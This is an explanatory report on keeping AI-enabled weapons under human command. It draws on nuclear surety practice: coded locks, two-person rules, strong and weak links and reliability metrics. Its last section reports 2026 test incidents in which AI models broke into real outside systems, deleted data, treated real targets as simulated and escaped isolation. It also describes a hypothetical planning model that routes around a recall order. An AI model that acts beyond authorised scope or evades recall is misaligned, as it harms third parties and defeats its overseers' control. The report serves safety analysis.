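# Reliable command and control of AI-enabled weapons

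## What command and control of weapons is, and the two ways it fails

Command and control (C2) is the system of people, procedures and equipment through which a lawful authority directs and stops forces and weapons. The people are commanders, their staffs and weapon operators. The procedures include rules of engagement, which set out when and against whom a unit may use force. The equipment includes radios, radars and the software that produces a shared map of the battlefield. Nuclear weapons have their own system, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which warns of attack, supports the leader's decision and transmits the order.

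Armed forces are now adding AI to the command and control of weapons, both in munitions that recognise targets and in software that proposes them. In both cases, AI takes over choices that people used to make between seeing a target and striking it, but the commander is still accountable for the result.

### One engagement, from sensor to assessment

A strike with one small first-person-view drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Each drone has its own pilot, who steers it using its onboard camera. An operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to engage.

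Suppose a reconnaissance drone picks up an armoured vehicle behind a tree line. The sensor operator has authority only to report it. The report goes into Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, which merges feeds from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' messages. The commander then decides whether the vehicle is the enemy's, who else is near it and whether it is worth a drone. The commander's authority to use force is delegated from political leaders through senior officers, on the condition that it is used within the law of war and the rules of engagement. The order to strike passes that authority to the pilot, for this vehicle and this moment only. The pilot flies the drone in and can break off if an ambulance pulls up, as long as the video link holds. Afterwards another drone films the wreck, someone judges whether the strike hit the right thing, and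 the commander decides whether to strike again.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as the designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. Because the definition includes only people, software can do work at any step in this sequence (recognise the vehicle, rank it, assign a drone, steer the last kilometre, grade the damage) without holding authority. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the war in Iran, where AI already automated or advised on steps before and after firing.

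### Always and never

An engagement can fail in two opposite ways. In a failure to execute, the weapon does not carry out a valid order, for example because the link is jammed or the fuze is a dud. In an unintended engagement, the weapon uses force against a target, or at a time, that the responsible commander did not intend. Both failures are ruled out by the demand that a weapon always work when properly ordered and never act otherwise, which American nuclear weapons specialists call the always/never requirement.

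No real weapon meets this standard perfectly, and improving one half of it tends to worsen the other, as a simple lock shows. Suppose one officer holds the key to a locked launch switch. When a real order arrives, there is a 5% chance that the officer is out of reach, and in a false alarm there is a 1% chance that the officer turns the key anyway. Now suppose there are more officers with the same chances of failing, and the number of keys the lock needs can vary.

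| Lock | Valid order not carried out | Launch in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 1% |
| Two keys, both needed | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Two keys, either enough | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Three keys, any two enough | 0.73% | 0.03% |

Requiring both keys cuts wrongful launches a hundredfold but nearly doubles the chance that a proper order is not carried out, since either officer's absence can block it. Letting either key work has the opposite effect. The three-key lock beats the single key on both counts, so extra people and equipment can partly overcome the trade-off. But these figures come from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the officers err independently. If all three watch the same screen and it shows missiles that are not there, they may well all turn their keys, and the chance of a wrongful launch rises from 0.03% back towards 1%. Engineers call this a common-cause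 failure, and it is a particular worry with AI because identical copies of a model have identical faults.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons, and it openly accepts the trade-off. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, not as eliminating the risk "by never engaging targets". The directive gives no figure for "acceptable" and leaves an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, the directive requires it to break off or go back to the operator for more input. This rule favours preventing unintended engagements over ensuring that the weapon completes intended ones. A drone that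 breaks off may only miss a truck, but a gun that breaks off when a missile is seconds away from the ship it defends could lose the ship.

### The classes of AI-enabled weapon

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or the targeting system that feeds it, in which machine learning affects what the weapon attacks, when or how. The Pentagon's classes don't correspond to this category. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the Pentagon classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the weapon is.

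Decision support systems give a commander assessments, targets or recommended actions, but do not fire weapons. The leading example is the Maven Smart System, which fuses intelligence and helps American staffs find and develop targets. The Pentagon made it a formal program of record in March 2026. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, so it covers decision support software only if the software counts as part of one. CSIS argues that such software should count, because the lethal decision happens in the software that chooses targets and assigns drones to them. Separately, a House defence bill would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, including the choice of munition, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

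A semi-autonomous weapon system may engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives on a target), were semi-autonomous. An operator flew the weapon and chose the target, and the guidance could pursue it through the final dive even if the data link dropped. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a case that this distinction does not settle. A brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is hard to say whether an operator or the swarm selected those targets.

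An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Department of Defense includes operator-supervised weapons in this category. These also select their own targets, but an operator can step in and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A typical example is a ship's close-in gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches, ready to override it.

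The most certain example of autonomy without supervision is the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find, attack and destroy radar transmitters on its own since the early 1990s. It homes in on radar signals, which shows that a weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. A newer possible example is Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025 and reportedly uses AI to find, select and strike targets with no radio link. The extent of its autonomy is unclear. CSIS writes in one passage that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any large general-purpose AI models inside autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

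AI inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is a fifth class, defined by the weapons the system controls. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists five functions of NC3: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems or into formal launch procedures. A typical direct use would be a model that sorts real missile launches from false ones in early-warning data. Shanahan thought indirect use was almost certain. For example, an image-recognition model in an ordinary intelligence system can influence the information that reaches a president, possibly without the president or any advisers knowing. The US Air Force alone owns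 more than 100 separate NC3 systems, not counting the conventional sensors and networks that feed them.

A weapon's hardware alone often doesn't determine how autonomous it is. The American arms company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. An Altius used that way is semi-autonomous. Outsiders can find it hard to judge how autonomous a weapon is. After a 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya without a data link to its operators, some analysts called it fully autonomous, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes.

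"Human in the loop" is an imprecise phrase because it covers both a person who approves a list of 80 targets in a minute and one who studies a single target for an hour. The Congressional Research Service uses it for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for the rest, but Directive 3000.09 never uses it. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service reads as human involvement in how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A usable requirement has to specify which decision the person makes (the type of target, the individual target, the moment of firing, the abort), which post holds the authority, and what information and time the person gets. It also has to set the area and period for which an approval is valid, what the weapon does if no answer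 comes or the link fails, and how quickly a stop order takes effect.

### Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability

NSPM-11 requires any AI that American national security agencies adopt to have four properties, and defines each. Reliability is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is maintaining a level of performance across varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's actions and their consequences, and to correct it when needed. NSPM-11 also ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but no new text appears to have been public by early December 2026.

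Suppose a munition has a camera that recognises one type of rocket launcher. In summer trials over farmland it finds the launcher 98 times in 100, so it is reliable under those conditions. In snow it finds the launcher only 60 times in 100, so it is not robust. The unit then wants it not to attack any launcher parked beside a house. The munition is steerable if its developers can retrain or instruct the model to do that, but not if the model can only label an image "launcher" or "not launcher". If the munition has no data link, nobody can watch it or call it back after launch, so it is uncontrollable in flight however accurately it recognises launchers.

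An ordinary piloted drone, by contrast, is controllable but not robust. Its pilot can correct it until the last second, but most such drones fall or drift off course once jamming cuts the link, as CSIS notes. Onboard autonomy solves the jamming problem by letting the drone operate without the link, but the operator would have used that link to recall it. A system can also be steerable without being controllable. A language model that assigns drones to targets might follow its written instructions closely and still issue taskings faster than any staff could check them.

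Because reliability is defined as performing "as required", a reliability figure depends on what the written requirement covers. If the requirement is a hit rate, a munition that strikes every launcher can pass even if it occasionally strikes a school bus too. The requirement has to cover both halves of always/never for the figure to reflect how well the weapon meets the "never" half.

### Loss of control and its three causes

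Loss of control is a state in which the responsible people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, whatever the cause. Loss of control and unintended engagement can each occur without the other. A commander who bombs the wrong building because of bad intelligence still has full control of the weapon and can halt the next strike. A drone that loses its network connection and continues toward the target its commander chose is out of control, even though it has not yet attacked anything it wasn't meant to.

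The most familiar cause is malfunction, such as a broken part, a software bug or a fading radio signal. The second is subversion, in which an enemy or an insider interferes with the commander's control of the weapon by breaking into its software, tampering with a component at the factory, feeding it false signals or misusing legitimate access. The White House also wants no supplier to be able to disable or alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The third cause is a model acting on aims that its operators did not give it. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, which may not be the behaviour the designers wanted. For instance, a planning model rewarded for completing missions might treat a recall order as an obstacle and plan around it.

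The directive lists many ways that malfunction or enemy action can cause failure, including jamming, spoofing, decoys, coding errors and supply-chain infiltration. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention a model with aims of its own. The nearest provisions are a requirement that testers analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and a principle that people must be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Shanahan comes closer to the problem in warning about AI agents, programs that take initiative and carry out tasks across networks with little supervision. Shanahan judges that enforcing what such agents must not do will be far harder than directing them to a task.

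A drone may turn off its route because its compass has failed, because it is receiving a false satellite signal, or because its AI model has selected a different target. These causes can look identical from the ground. A second compass of the same make deals with a compass failure. A second satellite receiver does little against a false signal, because the enemy can deceive both receivers at once. If the model has selected a different target, every sensor may be working perfectly, and a backup running the same model would probably make the same turn.

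## How nuclear weapons are kept under command

Nuclear weapons designers have worked since the 1950s on the problem of safeguards that fail together, and their work is the best-documented example of reliable command over any weapon. Most of the public record is American. The codes, test results and many of the numerical requirements are secret, but the structure is public. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the "always" half of the always/never requirement positive control and the "never" half negative control.

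### From the president's order to the weapon

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. A command centre sends the order in code, as an Emergency Action Message, to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, set out the steps for handling the message in SI 526-01, an instruction issued in June 2020. The Nautilus Institute obtained a partly censored copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Its director, Peter Hayes (not the Peter Hays quoted above), gives the sequence in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) as transmission, receipt, decoding, validation, authentication, unlocking and release.

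A Minuteman missile crew consists of two officers in an underground launch centre. An enemy could prevent a launch by cutting off their communications, so the launch order can reach them by satellite, aircraft or ground station. If an attack destroys the launch centres, a crew aboard an E-6B Mercury aircraft can send launch commands to the missiles by radio.

A crew that loses contact with command and assumes the worst still lacks the code it needs to use its nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, missile crews need a launch code from outside, submarine crews need an authorisation code, and bomber crews need a code for the circuit that pre-arms their weapons.

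When a message arrives, the crew decodes it into a specific instruction. Encryption stops an enemy from reading the order, and accurate decoding stops the crew from carrying out the wrong one. The crew then checks that the message has the proper form and that its authentication codes match. These checks should catch a garbled transmission, an exercise message mistaken for a real one, and a forgery. They establish who sent the order but not whether it was wise, since a president misled by false warning data can still send an authentic message.

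The next step is unlocking the weapon. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock, inside the weapon or attached to it, that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. It is meant to stop people who have the weapon but no order to use it, such as thieves, a disobedient crew or an ally's air force. For some weapons, the code unlocks the delivery system instead. The Department of Defense manual chapter *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes one coded system that blocks the pre-arming of a bomber's weapons and another that blocks the launch of land-based missiles.

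Release means physically firing the missile or dropping the bomb, and even then the warhead may not be armed. A sensor in the arming circuit, commonly an accelerometer, keeps the circuit open until it registers the forces of a real flight, so a fall from a lorry would not arm the warhead.

Crew members work in pairs. The U.S. Air Force doctrine chapter *Nuclear Surety* (2020) applies this two-person rule to all Air Force nuclear operations. Both people must have passed personnel screening, know the task, and be able to spot a wrong action promptly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), Instruction 3150.02, also bars anyone with access to secrets about bypassing the weapons' safeguards from serving on these teams.

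A message needs only one working route to get through. Extra radio routes give a forger more places to try, but a false message needs the right codes whichever route it takes. Permission to use a weapon depends on every condition being met: a valid message, two people, the right code and, for many warheads, the expected flight conditions. NATO's arrangements, as the Department of Defense described them in 1996, add another condition when allied forces are to deliver American weapons. One order travels down a NATO chain to the allied unit, and another travels down an American chain to the American unit guarding the weapons. The Americans hand over the weapons only when a valid order has come through both chains.

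### The four surety standards

Surety is the American term for the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. Instruction 3150.02, dated 17 December 2024, bases it on four standards that derive from a directive of June 1960. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reproduces the original wording. William Stevens worked for three decades as an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety and control devices in American warheads.

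| What the standard is meant to prevent | 1960 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion in an accident | Covers weapons in accidents or incidents and weapons that a crew jettisons | Unchanged in substance |
| Deliberate misuse | Covers arming, launching, firing and releasing without a war order or the direction of competent authority | Adds pre-arming |
| Inadvertent use | Covers the same acts when nobody intends them | Adds pre-arming, and applies in "all normal and credible abnormal environments" |
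| Interference | Requires only measures for "adequate security" | Covers unauthorised access and actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to loss of a weapon or to its pre-arming, arming, launch or release |

The Air Force's 2020 doctrine already included the additions about pre-arming and abnormal environments, such as fires and crashes, so the 2024 revision concerned the last row. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, and the department rewrote them because its modernised weapons increasingly rely on digital technology.

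Stevens explains that under the old wording, security came to mean fences, badges and other obstacles to reaching a weapon. These do not stop an intruder who alters launch software remotely. The new wording covers such an attack, though a little awkwardly. The instruction's glossary still defines unauthorised access as close physical proximity to a weapon, so a remote attack has to count as an unauthorised action. The term "digital means" is broad enough to cover these attacks because it includes hardware, firmware, software and anything else that stores or carries data.

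Two provisions limit what the new text achieves. The changes take effect only after the department and the armed services publish their own implementing rules, and the older rules apply until then. The glossary defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen. Separate design rules set numerical limits on accidental detonation.

All four standards concern the "never" requirement. A bomb with its arming circuit permanently disconnected would meet them all but be useless as a deterrent. The instruction therefore requires surety to be consistent with operational needs, and Strategic Command measures the "always" requirement separately. Any organisation that applies the four standards to another weapon needs to adopt those separate measurements too.

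### Strong links, weak links and a signal that accidents rarely imitate

Codes and procedures do little to prevent an accidental detonation in a burning aircraft, where heat, impact or lightning might send electricity to a bomb's detonators. Engineers address this risk by first distinguishing reliability from safety. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, reliability is about what has to work, while safety is about how things fail and should not depend on anyone stepping in.

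The parts that set off the warhead sit inside a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can get through only at the strong links, which Kenderdine, a Sandia engineer, describes as energy switches with a built-in combination lock. A strong link can withstand severe heat, shock and high voltage, but a bad enough fire will destroy it. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the warhead needs to detonate and that fails at a fairly low level of heat or shock. In a fuel fire the weak link fails first, so the warhead can no longer detonate by the time the strong link fails. This works only if both parts are exposed to the same fire, so designers try to put them side by side.

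Under modern requirements, each firing set must have two independent strong links. One lets power through when it receives a signal of human intent, which a person has to enter because the weapon may not store it. The other responds to a signal of correct flight. The two links use different patterns, so a flaw that defeats one should leave the other working.

*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) explains how to choose a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. The signal is a series of steps, each of type A or type B, and a lock checks each step. A right step moves the lock on by one position, and a single wrong step jams it in the safe state. A 24-step signal has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns, so a purely random source has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of opening the lock before it jams.

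Accidents are not purely random, however. A damaged cable might send A over and over, and a vibrating contact might alternate between A and B. Either signal would open a lock whose pattern matched it, however long the pattern was. Spray and Cooper address this by designing patterns that a source with such regularities is less likely to produce than a random source is. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* warns that an estimate that treats the steps as independent can be deceptive if other traffic on the line makes one step more likely to follow another.

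The steps also have to travel one at a time, because if a computer along the way held the complete pattern, one fault could send all of it. Spray and Cooper argue that as long as the cables and computers in between don't store the pattern, nobody has to design, analyse or test them for safe behaviour in a crash. This greatly reduces the equipment that engineers have to trust. Only the device where a person enters the signal and the strong link, which typically holds the pattern in a set of steel teeth, have to behave predictably.

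The pattern that operates a strong link is usually unclassified, so the link gives little protection against a well-informed thief. The PAL, whose code is secret, is meant to provide that protection. Sandia has kept the two in separate hardware and separate departments. One reason, according to Stevens, is that they should operate at different times. For safety, the strong link should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably committed to its target, but the PAL should unlock soon after a valid order arrives so that the weapon is ready.

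These aims conflicted in one version of the B61 bomb. It stood on alert in Europe aboard F-4 fighters, which were too old to have equipment for sending the unique signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should enter the signal on the ground, when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link when it loaded the bombs, so they stood on alert with one of their two safeguards against accidental detonation disabled.

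### Why the locks came in, and why commanders resisted them

The coded lock began as a safety device. Sensors that detect flight are no use in a demolition charge, which soldiers place by hand. Don Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, had invented a switch that could fit inside such a weapon and would close only when it received a coded series of pulses from outside. In December 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory as their scientific adviser. They saw allied aircraft ready to take off with American nuclear weapons aboard, a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a lone American sentry on the tarmac. Sandia had briefed Agnew on the switch earlier that year, and he realised that it could also control who used a weapon.

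President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands on 6 June 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes the memorandum behind the decision, by the science adviser Jerome Wiesner. It separates four aims that a lock might serve, in rising order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single deranged person;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
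- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle;
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that has seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures at least partly met the aim of stopping one deranged person. Protecting a seized weapon would need further development, so that the weapon destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. Some American weapons now have such a system, which senses tampering and destroys critical components without human action. The whole programme for NATO was cheap by military standards, with extra funding that Stevens puts at $23 million. Wiesner expected the installation to finish by August 1964.

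Many officers disliked the idea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough given what operations required. Three high-level committees studied the question, and according to Stevens, in some of their work they recommended no hardware because they thought security alone was enough. The armed services also objected to Sandia's name for the device, "prescribed action link", and insisted on "permissive".

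The officers had reason to worry about readiness. Wiesner conceded that a weapon would not work if its combination failed to arrive from higher headquarters. A unit in Germany might survive a first strike that destroyed its headquarters and be left with bombs it could not unlock. The White House memorandum gives two replies. First, any control requires a way to send a "go" order, and the combination can be sent the same way. Second, if necessary, leaders could release the combinations to the American custodians in the field, which would restore the readiness and control that existed before the locks.

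The second reply is a substantial concession. Leaders would be most tempted to release the codes in a severe crisis, which is also when Wiesner's third aim, preventing unauthorised use under tension, matters most. How much a lock protects therefore depends on who holds the code at the time, which a description of the hardware does not show.

Wiesner also judged that such a simple lock would not make the weapons themselves less reliable. But the locks' batteries and chargers soon gave trouble, and Sandia sent engineers to work through the faults with the military units. Stevens recalls that the engineers also had to calm extreme resentment among the military. Some of it may have come from the implied distrust. The Air Force had told a Sandia manager that it had no goof-offs when Sandia promoted an earlier safety device as a "goofproofer".

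### How Strategic Command measures command

SI 526-01 quantifies how reliably command works. Its main measure is command and control procedures (CCP) reliability, the probability that crews receive a valid Emergency Action Message and then do everything needed to commit the weapon within the time allowed. If 97 of 100 crews in an exercise receive the message and 93 of those finish every step before the deadline, CCP reliability in that exercise is 0.93.

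Where feasible, a flight test runs from an exercise message to release. Otherwise the services may test the phases separately. Twice a year, for example, Minuteman crews go through every step of a launch, including turning the keys, while the missile stays in its silo. Each service chooses how to average its results, subject to Strategic Command's approval, and some averages can hide a recent problem. If crews succeed in 98% of trials for ten years and 88% in the eleventh, with the same number of trials each year, the cumulative average is still 97%.

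The instruction also sets grades for the radio links between the airborne launch crews and the missile sites, based on exercises called Giant Ball. A link that works at least 99% of the time over 12 months is green and one below 96% is red, with intermediate grades between. Hayes points out that nothing in the released text connects these grades to CCP reliability. If a link slips from 99% to 96.5%, a planner cannot tell from the instruction whether to lower the estimate for the crews who depend on it, or by how much. The grades can also be wrong by chance. A link whose true rate is 96%, on the edge of red, would score 99% or better in about 9% of runs of 100 calls.

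For war planning, Strategic Command calculates the probability that a weapon arrives at its target:

probability of arrival = PLS × WSR × PTP × (1 − PCLIP)

PLS is pre-launch survivability, the chance that the weapon survives until launch. WSR is weapon system reliability, the chance that the warhead detonates where it should if the enemy does not interfere. PTP is the chance that the weapon gets through the enemy's defences, and PCLIP appears to be the chance that it hits terrain on the way. To get the expected damage, planners multiply the result by the probability of damage, which depends on the weapon's yield and accuracy and the target's hardness.

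The formula does not include CCP reliability in WSR or any other term, although the services have to report it so that Strategic Command can spot deficiencies and trends. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that every crew receives the order and carries it out.

In an example with invented values, survivability is 0.95, weapon reliability is 0.90 and penetration is 0.95, with no risk from terrain. The probability of arrival is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81. If command reliability is 0.90, the probability that the president's order leads to a warhead on the target falls to 0.73. Planners who assume perfect command reliability would therefore expect 81 of 100 weapons to arrive instead of 73.

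The gap widens when planners assign two weapons to one target and command of both fails at once, for example because they share a broken link.

| Assumption about command | Chance that at least one of two weapons arrives |
|---|---|
| Command never fails (as in the formula) | 96% |
| Command fails 10% of the time, separately for each weapon | 93% |
| Command fails 10% of the time, for both weapons together | 87% |

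If a single failure can stop the order from reaching every weapon, adding weapons cannot raise the figure above 90%. Raising it further requires a better or more independent route for the order.

Hayes's main criticism is that leaving out command gives planners, and through them a president, false confidence that strikes will go as planned. In his example, a weapon reliability of 0.90 multiplied by a command reliability of 0.85 gives 0.765. He adds that the services' figures are hard to compare because their methods differ, that testing parts separately may miss failures of the whole system, and that secrecy prevents outsiders from judging any of it. American nuclear command runs on more than 200 different systems with no common operating system or programming language. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear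 force once in 27 months, and that he could not really explain why the system worked so well.

Strategic Command could answer that the arrival formula is meant to estimate only what the weapons will do once crews have committed them. Including command in the formula would produce one lower number and make it harder to see whether the missiles or the radios needed attention. Strategic Command could also cite an argument that Hayes endorses. In 1987 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, argued that nobody can give a meaningful single probability for communications in a nuclear war. Connectivity changes by the minute as explosions disturb the atmosphere, aircraft move out of range and generators run out of fuel. If Carter was right, multiplying by 0.85 or 0.90 would add false precision.

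Carter's argument is a good reason not to rely on a single number, but it does not justify a formula that in effect sets command reliability at 1. A planner could calculate arrival for peacetime, for heavy jamming and for the hours after a first strike, and show all three results. Hayes has less support for his suggestion that the figures make a president more likely to use nuclear weapons. The fear is plausible, but he offers no case in which such a figure influenced a leader.

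CCP reliability also leaves out the "never" half, because it counts only what crews do with valid messages. A crew that launched on any message, genuine or forged, would score perfectly. Hayes similarly notes that the arrival calculation gives no information about negative control. An exercise programme that measured both halves would also send invalid messages and count how many crews rejected them.

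### What carries over to AI-enabled weapons

AI is entering the nuclear system too. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, told Congress that AI would speed up human decisions and that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. Hays reports that Congress had already stated in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle that carrying out a launch decision requires positive human action. Strategic Command's 2020 instruction, SI 526-01, has no measures for checking such promises, though the command may have revised it since. Hayes lists some it would need, including false-alarm rates, performance against deceptive inputs and the timing of exchanges between people and software.

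Several nuclear principles apply directly to conventional weapons. The most useful is probably Spray and Cooper's method of limiting which parts have to be trusted. Like the wiring of a crashed bomber, a drone's AI model is too complicated for anyone to predict its behaviour in every situation. If the model neither holds nor can generate the signal that arms the warhead, a fault in the model cannot arm it. The two-person rule also applies, including its condition about competence. An officer who approves an AI system's target without the time or information to notice a mistake does not count as a second person under that rule. Wiesner's list is relevant because designers need to decide what each control is meant to prevent. A code that stops a thief from using a weapon does not prevent the weapon's model from picking the wrong truck after an authorized launch.

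Other parts of nuclear command and control depend on conditions that AI-enabled weapons do not share. Nuclear weapons are few, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Their crews can wait for a president to send a code because that will rarely, if ever, happen. A brigade that launches hundreds of drones a day has to delegate launch authority to junior commanders, so more people hold the code. Frequent use also means that even a low failure rate produces regular failures. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 launches, a force that fires 1,000 munitions a day will have a failure about every ten days.

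The nuclear locks also work because their logic is simple and stays the same. A strong link has one correct pattern, built in steel, and engineers can examine every way of getting it wrong. A model that recognises vehicles has no such pattern. It tends to be right on images like those it was trained on, and its developers may replace it several times a year, so evidence gathered on one version may not apply to the next. A steel interlock around the model would still work after these updates, but it can enforce only conditions that people can state in advance, such as a time limit, a boundary or a code, and cannot check whether the model has mistaken a tractor for a tank.

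One advantage of frequent use is that it lets commanders estimate how reliable their control is under fire, which Strategic Command has never been able to do. Hyten could point to 27 months of unbroken contact, but all of it was in peacetime, and Carter doubted that any peacetime test could predict what would happen in a nuclear war. A drone unit at the front finds out every day how often its links fail under real jamming, how often its operators reject a bad target and how long a recall takes to work. Its commanders can base their estimate on those results if the unit records them.

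## What advanced AI adds to the risk of losing control

A drone unit's records give little warning of a kind of failure that has not happened yet. The argument that advanced AI brings a new risk of losing control concerns such a failure, and it has five steps:

1. Armed forces are putting AI into targeting and command.
2. Capable models sometimes act in ways their operators did not authorise.
3. Weapons make such acts lethal and hard to reverse.
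4. Older safeguards assume components that can fail but do not pursue goals.
5. Command systems must therefore tolerate a component that may work against its orders.

The conclusion holds as long as the chance of an unauthorised act is more than negligible and the damage could be severe, whether or not the models are malicious or conscious.

### AI in targeting and command

Few people dispute the first step. The Maven Smart System is a program of record, and Russia's V2U drone reportedly finds its own targets. The evidence for the second step comes from large language models working as agents, which make plans, use software tools and work for hours. The model in a drone's camera is usually a narrow one that takes in an image and returns a label, so the behavior of these agents is weak evidence of how it will behave.

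General-purpose models are most likely to enter the chain of command through the software that military staff use to summarise intelligence, rank targets and assign drones, rather than through the weapons themselves. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI for crisis decisions, from spotting patterns in intelligence to planning for contingencies. The risk depends heavily on what the model can do without human approval. An officer can catch a bad ranking if the model only displays it, but may not learn of the mistake until the strike if the model can also send taskings to drones over the network.

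### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and it found a fourth in August. It published a fuller study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September 2026.

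All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine, and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was incorrectly told that there was no internet access, and it was not given a list of the systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard for such tests. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

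| Model | Runs | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
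| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped on discovering the mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational problems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with the testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet. The models' written reasoning also described the outside world as simulated. In September Anthropic revised its account and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. The misconfiguration still explained how the models reached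 real systems, but the company now attributed their attacks to two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in favour of carrying on) and recklessness (persisting with a task even when that could do harm).

This revision rests largely on experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through an incident, sometimes after editing the evidence. Stronger hints that the setting was real made Mythos 5 mention possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model, which had stopped by itself in the original incident, carried on in most of the reruns, so an investigator with only the original log would have overestimated how reliably it would stop. Anthropic also searched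 its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so misconfiguration cannot explain what happened. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. Isolating a model does not always work either. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment.

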